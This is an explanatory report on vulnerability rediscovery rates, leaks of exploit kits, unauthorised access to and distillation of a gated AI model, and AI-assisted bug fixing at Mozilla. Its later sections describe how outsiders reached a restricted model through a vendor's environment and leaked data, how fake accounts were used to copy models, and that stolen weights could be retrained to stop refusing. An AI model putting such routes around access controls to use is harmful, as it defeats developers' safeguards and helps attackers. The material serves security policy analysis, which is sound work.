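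In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Andy Ozment counted how often people had independently found the same flaw in Microsoft's products. Microsoft's security bulletins sometimes credit several people with reporting the same flaw. For the bulletins from 2002 to 2004, Ozment asked those people, or checked their published reports, to see whether they had worked independently. Of 182 flaws with a credited finder, at least 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders.

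This was probably an undercount. A second report could reach Microsoft only while the company was preparing its patch, which usually took less than three months, and Microsoft may not have credited every duplicate. Ozment also suggested that searches overlap because people use similar tools and concentrate on the small part of a program that matters most for security, and because many people look for more examples of a new kind of flaw once someone publicises it. In a later paper, *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Ozment criticised models that treat discoveries as independent events.

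### Two studies from 2017

Two research groups published much larger studies in 2017 and got very different answers. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied 207 exploits for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. The exploits came from a private group, code-named BUSBY, which had found most of the flaws itself between 2002 and 2016. Ablon believed the collection resembled what a government might hold.

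The study's collision rate is the share of exploits an owner would throw out at each regular check of the stockpile because their flaws had become public. The median is 5.76% if the owner checks once a year and 0.87% if the owner checks every 90 days. Over the whole 14 years, about 40% of the flaws became public.

Ablon and Bogart also estimated how long a flaw stays secret. Many of BUSBY's flaws were still unknown to the public when the study ended, so the researchers used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Using 127 exploits with adequate dates, they estimated an average life of 6.9 years (95% confidence interval, 5.4 to 8.8 years). A quarter of the flaws became public within 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor the operating system reliably predicted how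 long a flaw would stay secret, though with so few exploits the study could have missed a real difference.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) instead used the records of four software projects. They counted a rediscovery when two parties reported the same flaw before the project published a fix. In one case, a member of the Google Chrome community reported a flaw on 3 February 2011, and a Microsoft employee reported the same one eleven days later. Almost all the flaws they studied were of high or critical severity.

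| Software | Period | Flaws | Flaws with at least one duplicate report | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries happened within about a month of the first report. Within three months, a second party had found 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws.

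### Why the two studies disagree

The researchers studied different kinds of flaws. BUSBY's specialist staff kept flaws that they could turn into working exploits. Herr and colleagues included every serious flaw reported to four open-source projects, whether or not an attacker could easily use it. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws), gave Herr and colleagues figures suggesting that people find the worst flaws less often. It had seen duplicate reports for 16.9% of flaws in its most severe category, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two.

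The two studies also defined a collision differently. In the RAND study, somebody outside BUSBY had to find the flaw and make it public. In *Taking Stock*, two different parties had to report it to the same project, and for Chrome one of them could be Google's own security team or automated testing system. Many of these finders also used similar or identical tools. Ablon and Bogart thought private exploit developers and public bug hunters might look for different things, partly because automated testing and careful reading of code tend to turn up different flaws. That would lower RAND's rate and raise the rate among people who all report to Google.

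Neither study measured how often attackers find flaws that defenders already know about, which is the figure defenders most want. An intelligence service that found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet would not have shown up in RAND's data, as Ablon pointed out in an interview for CyberScoop's *Zero-day study*. A criminal who found a Chrome flaw and never reported it would also have gone uncounted. Both rates could therefore underestimate the danger. Even rediscovery by friendly parties can go unrecorded. In 2014 a Google researcher and a Finnish company found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other, after it had gone unnoticed for years, but the project credited only the Google researcher.

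The Android rate could also be unusually high. The data begin in July 2015, when a security company publicised Stagefright, a set of flaws that let an attacker take over a phone by sending it a media file. Other people then knew to search the same part of Android, and several of the duplicates in the study are related flaws that they found separately.

Risk Based Security, in an analysis on Flashpoint's website, complained that nobody could check RAND's result because the data were secret. It also thought the range of RAND's estimates, from under 1% to 40%, undermined the study's credibility. That second criticism is weak, because the lower figure covers 90 days and the higher one covers 14 years, when more flaws become public. To show how much the choice of data matters, the company built its own collection from Microsoft's credits. Nine researchers had found one of the flaws in it. The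 collection also seemed to include a false collision, where one person had sold the same flaw to two bounty programmes.

An early draft by Herr and colleagues covered more than 4,300 flaws and put the annual rediscovery rate at 15% to 20%. They had relied on duplicate labels in Chrome's bug database, but some of those duplicates came from Google's automated testing system finding a flaw twice, or from one person reporting it twice. In the October 2017 revision, they checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and kept only those with two different finders. Chrome's rate fell by about three percentage points, and Firefox's fell from 17.1% to 14.0%.

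The Android rate of 13.9% did not change, but the period it covers is uncertain. The draft gave it for 60 days, while the revision gives it for "one month". Both labels may describe the same reports, because Google supplied the dates as whole months, and a duplicate filed in the calendar month after the original can arrive up to about 60 days later. For 90 days, the draft gave 19%, close to the revision's 20.2% at three months.

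### A thousand secret flaws held for 90 days

To see how much the choice of study matters, suppose that a group of defenders finds 1,000 flaws and needs 90 days to get them fixed. If the chance that someone else finds a flaw within a year is *a*, and the risk is the same every day, the chance within 90 days is

1 − (1 − *a*)^(90/365)

With RAND's annual rate of 5.7%, this calculation gives 1.4%, so other people would find about 14 of the 1,000 flaws. At Android's rate, they would find about 200.

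RAND's own 90-day figure gives 9 flaws, fewer than the formula does, probably because rediscoveries come in bursts. A median doesn't reflect the size of the bursts, and shorter intervals are more likely to contain no rediscoveries. RAND's median for 30-day periods was zero, even though some flaws did become public in some months. The 90-day rates also varied widely, with a median of 0.87% and a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points. The average number of flaws lost in 90 days was therefore probably higher than 9.

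The average life of 6.9 years also suggests a higher rate. Under the constant-risk survival model that Ablon and Bogart chose, it means that about 13.5% of flaws become public each year, more than double their headline 5.7%. Part of the difference arises because the 5.7% is a median. They also used different sets of exploits for the two estimates, and left out of the survival analysis any exploits whose flaws had vanished when programmers rewrote the code. At 13.5% a year, other people would find about 35 of the 1,000 flaws in 90 days.

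| Basis of the estimate | Found by others within 90 days | Out of 1,000 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, median of 90-day intervals | 0.87% | 9 |
| RAND, 5.7% a year at constant risk | 1.4% | 14 |
| RAND, average life of 6.9 years at constant risk | 3.5% | 35 |
| Chrome, duplicates by three months | 9.5% | 95 |
| Android, duplicates by three months | 20.2% | 202 |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. The Chrome and Android rates are the better guide for defenders with a backlog of ordinary serious flaws in popular software, because RAND studied flaws that specialists had selected for secret use. But most of the second finders in the Chrome and Android records were friendly, so the table does not show how many of the 1,000 flaws attackers would find.

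The public records also don't fit a constant risk, because so many duplicates arrive in the first month. If that pattern holds, a defender who takes 30 days to fix a flaw has already run most of the risk of a 90-day delay. The pattern may be exaggerated, though. Once a project publishes a fix, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so Herr and colleagues could not see how many would have found it later.

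At a rediscovery rate of 5.7%, Rescorla's inequality implies that reporting a flaw reduces harm only if secret attacks would do more than about 16 times as much damage as public ones. At Android's 21.9%, the threshold is only 3.6 times. However, the inequality concerns rediscovery over the software's whole life, and even RAND's rate reached 40% over 14 years, which lowers the threshold to 1.5 times. A low annual rate is therefore a weak argument for keeping a flaw secret for many years.

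### What AI changes

All of these figures predate AI models that can search code for flaws. Willy Tarreau helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. In a comment that Willison republished on 3 April 2026, he described how those reports had changed. Two years earlier, the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week. In 2025 it received about ten a week, and worthless AI-generated reports accounted for the increase. By early 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct. It was also receiving duplicates every day, in which two people had found the same bug, possibly with different tools. Tarreau said this had never happened before.

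Tarreau's figures allow a rough estimate of how many bugs have two finders. If the list receives ten reports a day and one is a duplicate, one of the nine distinct bugs (11%) has two finders. If it receives five, the share is 25%. Android's rate falls within this range, but the list's duplicates came much closer together than Android's. Tarreau gave no exact count of duplicates, so the true share could be higher.

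In May, Tarreau proposed that anyone who finds a Linux kernel bug with AI help must treat it as public, because several researchers find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". The reporter should still withhold the code that triggers the bug and give it to the maintainers privately if they ask. The maintainers already treated a bug as public if anyone could find it with a widely available scanner, and they extended this to AI tools. The rule is now in the kernel's *Security bugs* document.

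Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, drew the same conclusion on 17 May. He called AI-detected bugs "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026) quotes him telling anyone who had found a bug with AI that somebody else had probably found it too.

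The duplicates are good evidence that people were finding the bugs independently, since reporters could not read one another's messages on the private list. They are weaker evidence of how often people find the same dangerous flaw. According to the kernel's new documentation, most bugs sent to the security team are ordinary ones that reporters have mistaken for security problems, and people may find the same easy bug more often than the same hard one. Some reporters had also found bugs that the maintainers had fixed weeks earlier, presumably by scanning older code. An attacker could use such a bug only against machines that lacked the fix.

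Tarreau's comment appeared four days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so most of the people sending duplicates were probably using tools that anyone, including attackers, could buy or download. For flaws that these tools can find, it makes little difference who gets the strongest model, and a long period of secrecy offers little protection.

The developers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, have also had a surge of reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that the reports were better than ever and that he was spending almost all his days on them. He worries that the backlog will keep growing if reports arrive faster than the team can handle them. That would leave flaws unfixed for longer, giving others more time to find them. Stenberg did not give a figure for duplicates there, so curl's experience shows that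 many people are searching the same code but not how often they find the same flaw.

### Do similar models find the same flaws?

AI will probably make collisions more common. Rescorla relied on differences between people, which shrink when everyone uses one of a few models, particularly if some developers train their models on other models' outputs. Two people may also give the model similar instructions and point it at the same popular program. Every new release sends many people back to the same code at the same time. Ozment listed similar tools first among the causes of rediscovery.

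The June dispute over Fable 5 fits this expectation. Three weaker models from three companies all identified the vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers had found with Fable 5. But Anthropic gave the three models the problems, so the result shows only that the models' abilities overlapped, not that they would have searched in the same places.

The main counterargument is that large programs contain so many undiscovered flaws that two parties can both find some but rarely the same ones. Security experts disagreed about this long before they had AI. Ablon and Bogart cite Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote *Taking Stock*, for the view that vulnerabilities are plentiful, which would mean attackers can always find more. They cite Dan Geer for the view that there are few enough for the US government to corner the market by buying them, in which case defenders could eventually fix most of them.

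Estimates of the number of flaws are too rough to show how often two parties will find the same one. Ablon and Bogart cite an estimate of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, and 10 to 100 times fewer after thorough review, but most bugs are not vulnerabilities. They also cite a study that found at most 0.033 reported vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in OpenBSD, a carefully reviewed system. At that rate, a program of ten million lines would have about 330 vulnerabilities, not counting those that nobody has reported.

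Ozment tried to estimate how many vulnerabilities remained unreported by fitting models to the declining rate at which people found them in OpenBSD 2.2 over 30 months. The two best-fitting models predicted that only about 4 and about 11 remained, although he later found with more data that the supply was running out more slowly. Such models can only predict what people will find with the methods they already use. The 27-year-old flaw that Anthropic found with Mythos Preview entered OpenBSD in about 1999, within the period that Ozment studied. A better search method can therefore make more flaws findable when the supply seems to be running out.

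One scan by a strong model probably does not find every vulnerability, even in a small and heavily audited program, though the evidence here is only a small test on curl. Mythos Preview found one vulnerability in curl. Another AI scan in 2026 produced 45 findings, and according to Stenberg's blog, the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Whichever scan came first missed something that the other found, unless programmers introduced the additional flaws between the two scans.

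However, a large supply of flaws does not rule out frequent collisions. What matters is whether some flaws are much easier to find than others. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that one search finds flaw *i*, and suppose that the defenders' and attackers' searches are equally good. The chance that both find it is *p*ᵢ². The expected share of the defenders' finds that the attackers also make is then approximately

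Σ*p*ᵢ² / Σ*p*ᵢ

If a large program has 10,000 flaws and a search has a 5% chance of finding each one, the search finds 500 on average, and a second search finds 5% of those again. This is Rescorla's random case. In a different program of the same size, 1,000 flaws might be easy to find, with a 40% chance each, and the other 9,000 hard, with a chance of about 1.1% each. A search still finds 500 on average, but a second search finds 32% of those again, more than six times as many as in the random case.

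The difference is larger if defenders have time to search repeatedly, for example by running five searches and fixing everything they find before attackers run their first.

| | All flaws equally hard | 1,000 easy flaws, 9,000 hard |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found in one search | 500 | 500 |
| Share that a second search also finds | 5% | 32% |
| Flaws fixed after five searches | 2,262 | 1,411 |
| Flaws that attackers then find in one search | 387 | 126 |

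In the second case, defenders fix fewer flaws but prevent more of the attackers' discoveries, because the flaws they fix are the ones attackers are most likely to find. This is the best argument for giving defenders a head start with the same kind of model that attackers will eventually use. The number of flaws fixed is also a poor measure of protection, because defenders can fix many flaws that no attacker's model would find.

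The attackers in this example still find 126 flaws, and one good one may be enough to get into a given system. Frequent collisions make each repair more valuable, but they do not make the software safe if it has many flaws. The example also assumes that the two sides' successes are independent after accounting for the difficulty of each flaw. If their models miss the same kinds of flaws, or both search the same unusual code especially closely, the overlap would be even greater.

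The kernel reports favour the second case. If two searches found bugs at random from a huge supply, they would rarely find the same one on the same day, even if both found many. Human researchers similarly told Ablon and Bogart that when someone discloses a flaw, many others start searching the same part of the code. The curl scans suggest that a single search also misses some harder flaws. Together, the kernel reports and curl scans suggest a large supply in which some flaws are much easier to find than the rest.

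The chance of rediscovery can also change suddenly. While only selected defenders have a model that can find a certain flaw, outsiders must rely on human skill or weaker tools, and the flaw may stay secret for years, as the one in OpenBSD did. Once attackers get a comparable model, many of them can search the same popular programs within days. An average annual rate, such as RAND's 5.7%, does not reflect this jump. Defenders who plan by it could leave a flaw unfixed for a year because the risk seems low, then learn that several attackers found it within a week of a new open-weight model's release.

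## Leaked exploits, stolen access and copied models

Attackers can also take a capability from the people who already have it. Governments and their contractors have strong reasons to keep their hacking tools secret, yet some have lost them. These losses give some idea of how long a restricted AI model might stay restricted.

### Four leaks of hacking tools

The best-known case is EternalBlue, a Windows exploit widely attributed to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Microsoft fixed the flaw it used on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. On 12 May, attackers used it in WannaCry, a self-spreading program that encrypted files and demanded payment. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) counts 59 days from the fix to WannaCry, but only 28 of them came after the exploit was public. A second attack,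 NotPetya, used EternalBlue on 27 June. Both spread through machines that still lacked the March fix.

A theft from Trenchant went unnoticed for much longer. Trenchant, part of the American defence contractor L3Harris, makes exploits and sells them only to the US government and its allies. It kept its code on a network with no internet connection. Peter Williams, an executive who was allowed to use that network, copied exploits from it onto a portable drive and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* sets out the dates from court documents:

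| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | Williams contacts the broker under a false name and sells his first exploit for about $240,000 |
| December 2023 | He signs a contract worth $2 million for another tool |
| October 2024 | Trenchant learns that a foreign broker has some of its tools. Williams becomes general manager and oversees the employee running the inquiry |
| June 2025 | He sells one more tool, days before he meets FBI investigators |
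| August 2025 | The FBI confronts him with its evidence and he confesses |
| February 2026 | A court sentences him to seven years and three months in prison |

Trenchant took 30 months to learn of the leak, and the FBI confronted Williams, the man responsible, ten months later. The company's inquiry correctly found no break-in, because Williams already had access. He admitted to stealing eight components, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

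Williams's contracts promised further payments for as long as the exploits kept working, so he and the broker, Operation Zero, both gained by keeping the flaws secret from the software's makers. The US Treasury said that Operation Zero had resold the exploits to at least one unauthorised user, MeriTalk reported, and Williams noticed a South Korean broker using code he had sold. Prosecutors believed that attackers had probably used the exploits on many victims, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. They did not publicly identify the flaws, so outsiders cannot check whether anyone has fixed them.

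The third case is Coruna, a kit of 23 exploits that takes over an iPhone when its user visits a web page. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) covers most of its recent history, and *Coruna* by the Russian security company Kaspersky covers the earliest part.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Kaspersky discovers Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones, and reports the flaws to Apple, which fixes them |
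| December 2023 | Apple releases iOS 17.2, probably the newest version when the kit's developers last worked on it |
| 22 January 2024 | Apple fixes the flaw that lets the kit into the newest iPhone software it can attack |
| February 2025 | Google captures parts of the kit, in use by a customer of a surveillance company |
| Summer 2025 | A suspected Russian espionage group uses it on visitors to Ukrainian websites |
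| End of 2025 | Criminals operating from China use it on fake finance and cryptocurrency websites |
| 3 March 2026 | Google publishes its findings |

Two of Coruna's exploits use flaws from Operation Triangulation. That is weak evidence of shared code, because details of the flaws had long been public and other people had written their own exploits for them. But Kaspersky compared the code and found that Coruna contains an updated version of the original exploit, and that all five of the kit's iPhone kernel exploits come from the same source code. Somebody with that source code had kept developing it after Kaspersky exposed the campaign, and criminals ended up with a later version of the spies' tool.

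The original owner is less certain. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a WIRED passage in which Rocky Cole, a co-founder of the phone security company iVerify, says Coruna was very likely a US government tool. Cole based this on the code, which resembles modules publicly attributed to the US government and seems to have been written by native English speakers. Google did not name an owner. It said it was unclear how the kit had spread, but that its three successive users suggested an active market in second-hand exploits.

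DarkSword, another iPhone kit, spread faster. Researchers disclosed it in March 2026, and within a week a newer version was on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. *An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a variant that began infecting a phone as soon as an Instagram ad loaded. Other criminals reached victims through online shops that still loaded code from an expired domain, which a traffic seller had bought. The shops and other sites in that seller's network received an estimated 135 million visits a month, but nobody has reported how many phones the attackers infected. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) links more than 480 advertising domains to a separate operation that spread kits from the Coruna and DarkSword families. The operation ran from May to November and targeted people in more than 47 countries.

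### How long the secrets lasted

More than two years passed between Kaspersky's discovery of the Triangulation campaign and the first criminal use of Coruna that Google saw. Trenchant's exploits were on sale for two and a half years before the company knew. Published tools went into mass use much sooner, within four weeks for EternalBlue. This is probably because a spy who pays millions for an exploit uses it on only a few chosen people, since wide use would reveal it to the software's maker. Once the code is public, there is no secret left to protect, and criminals use it on anyone they can reach.

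Two of the cases also show that a leak can follow from legitimate access. Williams was a trusted manager, and the first user of Coruna that Google saw was a customer of a surveillance company. A contractor can vet its employees and customers, but it cannot control what a customer's staff or a broker does with a file.

Nobody can calculate a yearly leak rate from these histories, because the number of secret tools is unknown. The histories omit tools that never leaked, which makes secrecy look harder than it is, and leaks that the owner never discovered, which has the opposite effect. The exploits that Ablon and Bogart studied for RAND help correct the first bias, because the researchers did not choose them for having leaked. Many of the flaws behind those exploits stayed secret for years. But the study would have missed a quiet theft like Williams's, in which hostile buyers got the exploits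 and the public heard nothing.

Every Coruna attack that Google observed came more than a year after Apple fixed the flaw that the kit uses to get into the newest iPhone software it can attack. Google found that the kit did not work against the latest iPhone software, so its spread to criminals made no difference to people who had updated their phones. A leak of a gated model's findings does much less damage if defenders fix the flaws before the leak and people install the fixes.

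### What can leak from a gated model

An exploit is a small file that works on a particular flaw. A gated model can leak in several ways, which differ in what the attacker gains and whether the developer can undo the loss.

| What gets out | What the attacker gains | Whether the developer can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | A private copy, which the attacker can retrain to stop refusing requests | No |
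| Use of the hosted model | The model's help until the developer closes the account | Yes, but the attacker keeps any exploits already made |
| The model's outputs | Material for training another model | No, though the developer can block further collection |
| Unfixed flaws it has found | The means to attack particular programs, without needing a model | No, but each installed fix makes one flaw useless on that machine |

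Theft of the weights would be the most serious loss, because it would give the thief alone the access that an open-weight release gives everyone. An intelligence service that stole them would have good reason to keep quiet, so the developer might believe that defenders still had a head start after they had lost it, as Trenchant believed its exploits were safe in 2023.

In October 2026, researchers from an outside group called Cathedral tested part of Anthropic's security. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that AI agents reached the company's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours. The researchers saw some sales, personnel and IT data, including meeting notes and internal messages. Anthropic said that they had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations, according to *Internal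 system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026). It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before the researchers reported it, and that it closed the access the same day.

If that account is right, the episode is weak evidence of how hard the weights are to steal, because the agents got into a different part of the company. Meeting notes and internal messages can still help a later intruder. Something similar had already happened with Mythos Preview.

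### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private Discord chat started using it without permission. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was hosted, using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps to train AI models. When Bloomberg reported the story about two weeks later, the group had been using the model continuously and still had access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report.

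Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to Mythos through a vendor's environment and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The group had used the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

According to Bloomberg, the group did not use Mythos Preview for cyberattacks. Under the definition used here, the defenders therefore kept their head start, but only because the intruders chose not to attack. A criminal group with the same access would have had a comparable capability from the day of the announcement.

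David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, went further, telling Fortune that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. He was inferring this from what a better-resourced attacker could do, and no public evidence shows that it happened. An intelligence service would have more people and money than the Discord group, but it might not have had a member with a contractor's access.

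Unlike sellers of exploit files, developers of hosted models can keep records of what each account does. After discovering an intrusion, a developer can look up which programs the intruder was examining and warn the maintainers. Trenchant could not do this because it could not see what its buyers did with the code. The records protect people only if the developer checks them soon enough, and the Discord group had access for at least two weeks.

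Stealing the model's findings can be easier than gaining access to the model. Anthropic and its partners have held reports of thousands of zero-days. A thief who copies one of these reports can start writing an exploit without having to find the vulnerability. Several organisations may also handle the report before the vulnerability is fixed, including some that never had access to the model.

### Copying a model through its outputs

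Distillation means training one model on another's answers. A company sends a strong model many tasks and trains its own model to imitate the responses, which doesn't require the strong model's weights. Developers watch for accounts that collect large numbers of answers, so a company that wants to hide what it is doing spreads its requests over many accounts.

Just Security reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of using more than 24,000 fake accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that a single account might look like an ordinary busy customer's.

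On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming six companies: the three that Anthropic had accused, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that the advisory listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as saying that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

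China had already rejected similar accusations in the spring, when its embassy in Washington called a White House memo on the subject "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. TechRadar quotes the embassy as saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) notes that the technique is legitimate and widely used. The dispute is about whether these companies used false accounts and broke the American developers' terms.

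Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser and a leading critic of distillation, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting and blocking it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at some cyber tasks in August, but it probably did not get most of its skill at building exploits by copying Mythos Preview directly. Anthropic never sold general access to Mythos Preview, so Z.ai could not have collected millions of its answers through ordinary accounts. The related public model, Fable 5, had been available for less than seven weeks in total by then, and it passed cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 could have learned general programming skills, which help with hacking, from Fable 5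 and other public models. Z.ai says the model practised finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, and this explanation fits the dates better than direct copying.

Gating a model gives some protection against distillation because it keeps the most valuable answers away from anyone who wants to collect them in bulk. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* similarly concluded in the spring that restriction may slow copying but will not stop other developers from reaching the same level.

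The catch-up lags of four to seven months already include any help that distillation gave, because they describe models that Chinese companies released. Distillation should therefore not be counted as an extra risk. If American developers learned to block it, the lag could grow. Theft of weights or of access, however, can end the head start before any rival has built a comparable model.

### Why more recipients mean more risk

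Every organisation that receives a gated model is another place where it can leak. Lindner thought a leak from Glasswing had been almost inevitable, since thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access. Researchers describe this kind of risk with a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. If recipient *i* has hazard rate *h*ᵢ and the recipients' leaks are independent, their rates add up. The chance of at least one leak by time *t* is

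1 − e^−(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ)*t*

If each recipient has a hazard rate of 1% a year, the rates for 50 recipients sum to 0.5, and the chance of at least one leak within a year is 1 − e^−0.5, or about 39%. The table covers shorter periods and other numbers of recipients. Glasswing began with about 50 organisations. The US government then reportedly resisted a plan to add 70, according to Just Security. Anthropic later announced about 150 more.

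| Recipients | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 50 | 12% | 22% | 39% |
| 120 | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| 200 | 39% | 63% | 86% |

A leak is as likely in three months with 200 recipients as in a year with 50. The 1% is an assumption, and the Discord case suggests it is too low. At that rate, 50 recipients would have about a 4% chance of a leak in any month, yet outsiders were using Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. One event cannot establish a rate, but the outsiders got access through a vendor's environment, and a count of the 50 official recipients would leave vendors out.

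A rate of 1% per organisation also requires a much lower rate per person. If each of the 50 organisations gives 100 people access, the average person's chance of causing a leak must stay below one in 10,000 a year. Anthropic reduced this part of the risk in October by limiting the number of users per organisation.

Recipients also differ in how careful they are. Suppose that 49 of them have a hazard rate of 0.5% a year and the last has a rate of 25%. The total is again about 0.5, so the chance of a leak within a year is still about 39%, but the last recipient accounts for about half the total. Without it, the chance would fall to about 22%. A developer can therefore reduce the risk more by refusing access to its least secure recipient, or improving that recipient's security, than by removing many careful ones.

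The calculation also assumes that leaks are independent, which is often untrue. Many recipients may rely on the same contractor or software, so that one break-in exposes all of them. The chance that any of the 50 recipients leaks in a given year would be 1% if they all leaked together or not at all, and 50% if no two ever leaked in the same year. For a given average risk per recipient, shared weaknesses therefore make a leak less likely, but a leak through one of them is harder to contain.

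One leak can also lead to another. The Discord group found Mythos Preview partly by using information stolen earlier from another company, Mercor. Attackers can pick the partner with the worst security from a published list, which makes a large group riskier than its average recipient's security would suggest. But an attacker with time for only a few attempts cannot try every recipient, so adding a well-protected one may add almost nothing to the total risk.

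The developer can also limit what each recipient can leak, as Anthropic does with its scanning product. A thief who broke into a customer's systems could steal that customer's list of flaws but could not use Mythos 5 on anyone else's software.

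## How much defenders find and fix during early access

Each flaw that developers fix makes a stolen list of flaws less useful to attackers and leaves one fewer for a rival model to find. In 2026, however, defenders found flaws much faster than they fixed them, except in some organisations that were fixing their own code.

### From a model's report to a released fix

In early 2026, researchers at Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, search the source code of Mozilla's Firefox browser. According to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Claude reported the first flaw after 20 minutes. It was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up, so an attacker may be able to put their own data there. One researcher reproduced the flaw on a separate virtual machine, and two colleagues checked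 it again. The team then sent Mozilla a description of the flaw and a patch that Claude had written and they had checked. By the time they had finished, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser.

Mozilla's engineers then had their own work to do. A program's maintainers must check whether several crashes come from one mistake and whether somebody has already reported it. They judge how serious the flaw is, write or correct the patch, test that it removes the flaw without breaking anything else, and release it.

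AI speeds up some of these steps. A model can write a small test case that triggers the flaw, which makes the flaw much easier to reproduce, and it can draft a patch. Ben Asher and colleagues built tools that let a model check its own patches by trying to trigger the flaw again and then running the program's ordinary tests. They could not guarantee that a patch that passes these checks is good enough to use, and advised maintainers to review it as strictly as any other outsider's code.

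Judging severity still depends mostly on people, because it requires knowing how others use the program. Daniel Stenberg of the curl project told a conference in October that each report takes hours or days to assess, and that better reports take longer. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick, according to the slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026).

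Models also tend to overrate the severity of the flaws they find. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and a program's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. A maintainer who trusted the model's ratings would treat many minor flaws as urgent.

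### Mozilla's 423 fixes in a month

Mozilla has published the most detailed account of what a defender can do with early access. Its work began with the Opus 4.6 search, which covered nearly 6,000 files in two weeks and produced 112 reports. Mozilla counted 22 of the findings as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025.

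*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes the search system that Mozilla then built. The system gives a model one file, tells it that the file contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and build a test case that proves it. It runs this process on many temporary machines in parallel. It also removes duplicates, tracks each bug and sends it to the right engineers. Mozilla's Brian Grinstead said in an interview that TechRadar quoted that the system produces "almost no false positives" because the model has to demonstrate each bug.

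Mozilla developed this system with Opus 4.6, so when it received Mythos Preview it only had to swap the model. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 bugs that Mozilla had found with Mythos Preview. Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs. It said that 111 of these fell into three groups of roughly equal size, so the table gives approximate figures for each group.

| How Mozilla learned of the bug | Fixed in April 2026 |
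|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models | About 37 |
| Other internal methods, such as automated testing with random inputs | About 37 |
| Reports from outsiders | 41 |
| Total | 423 |

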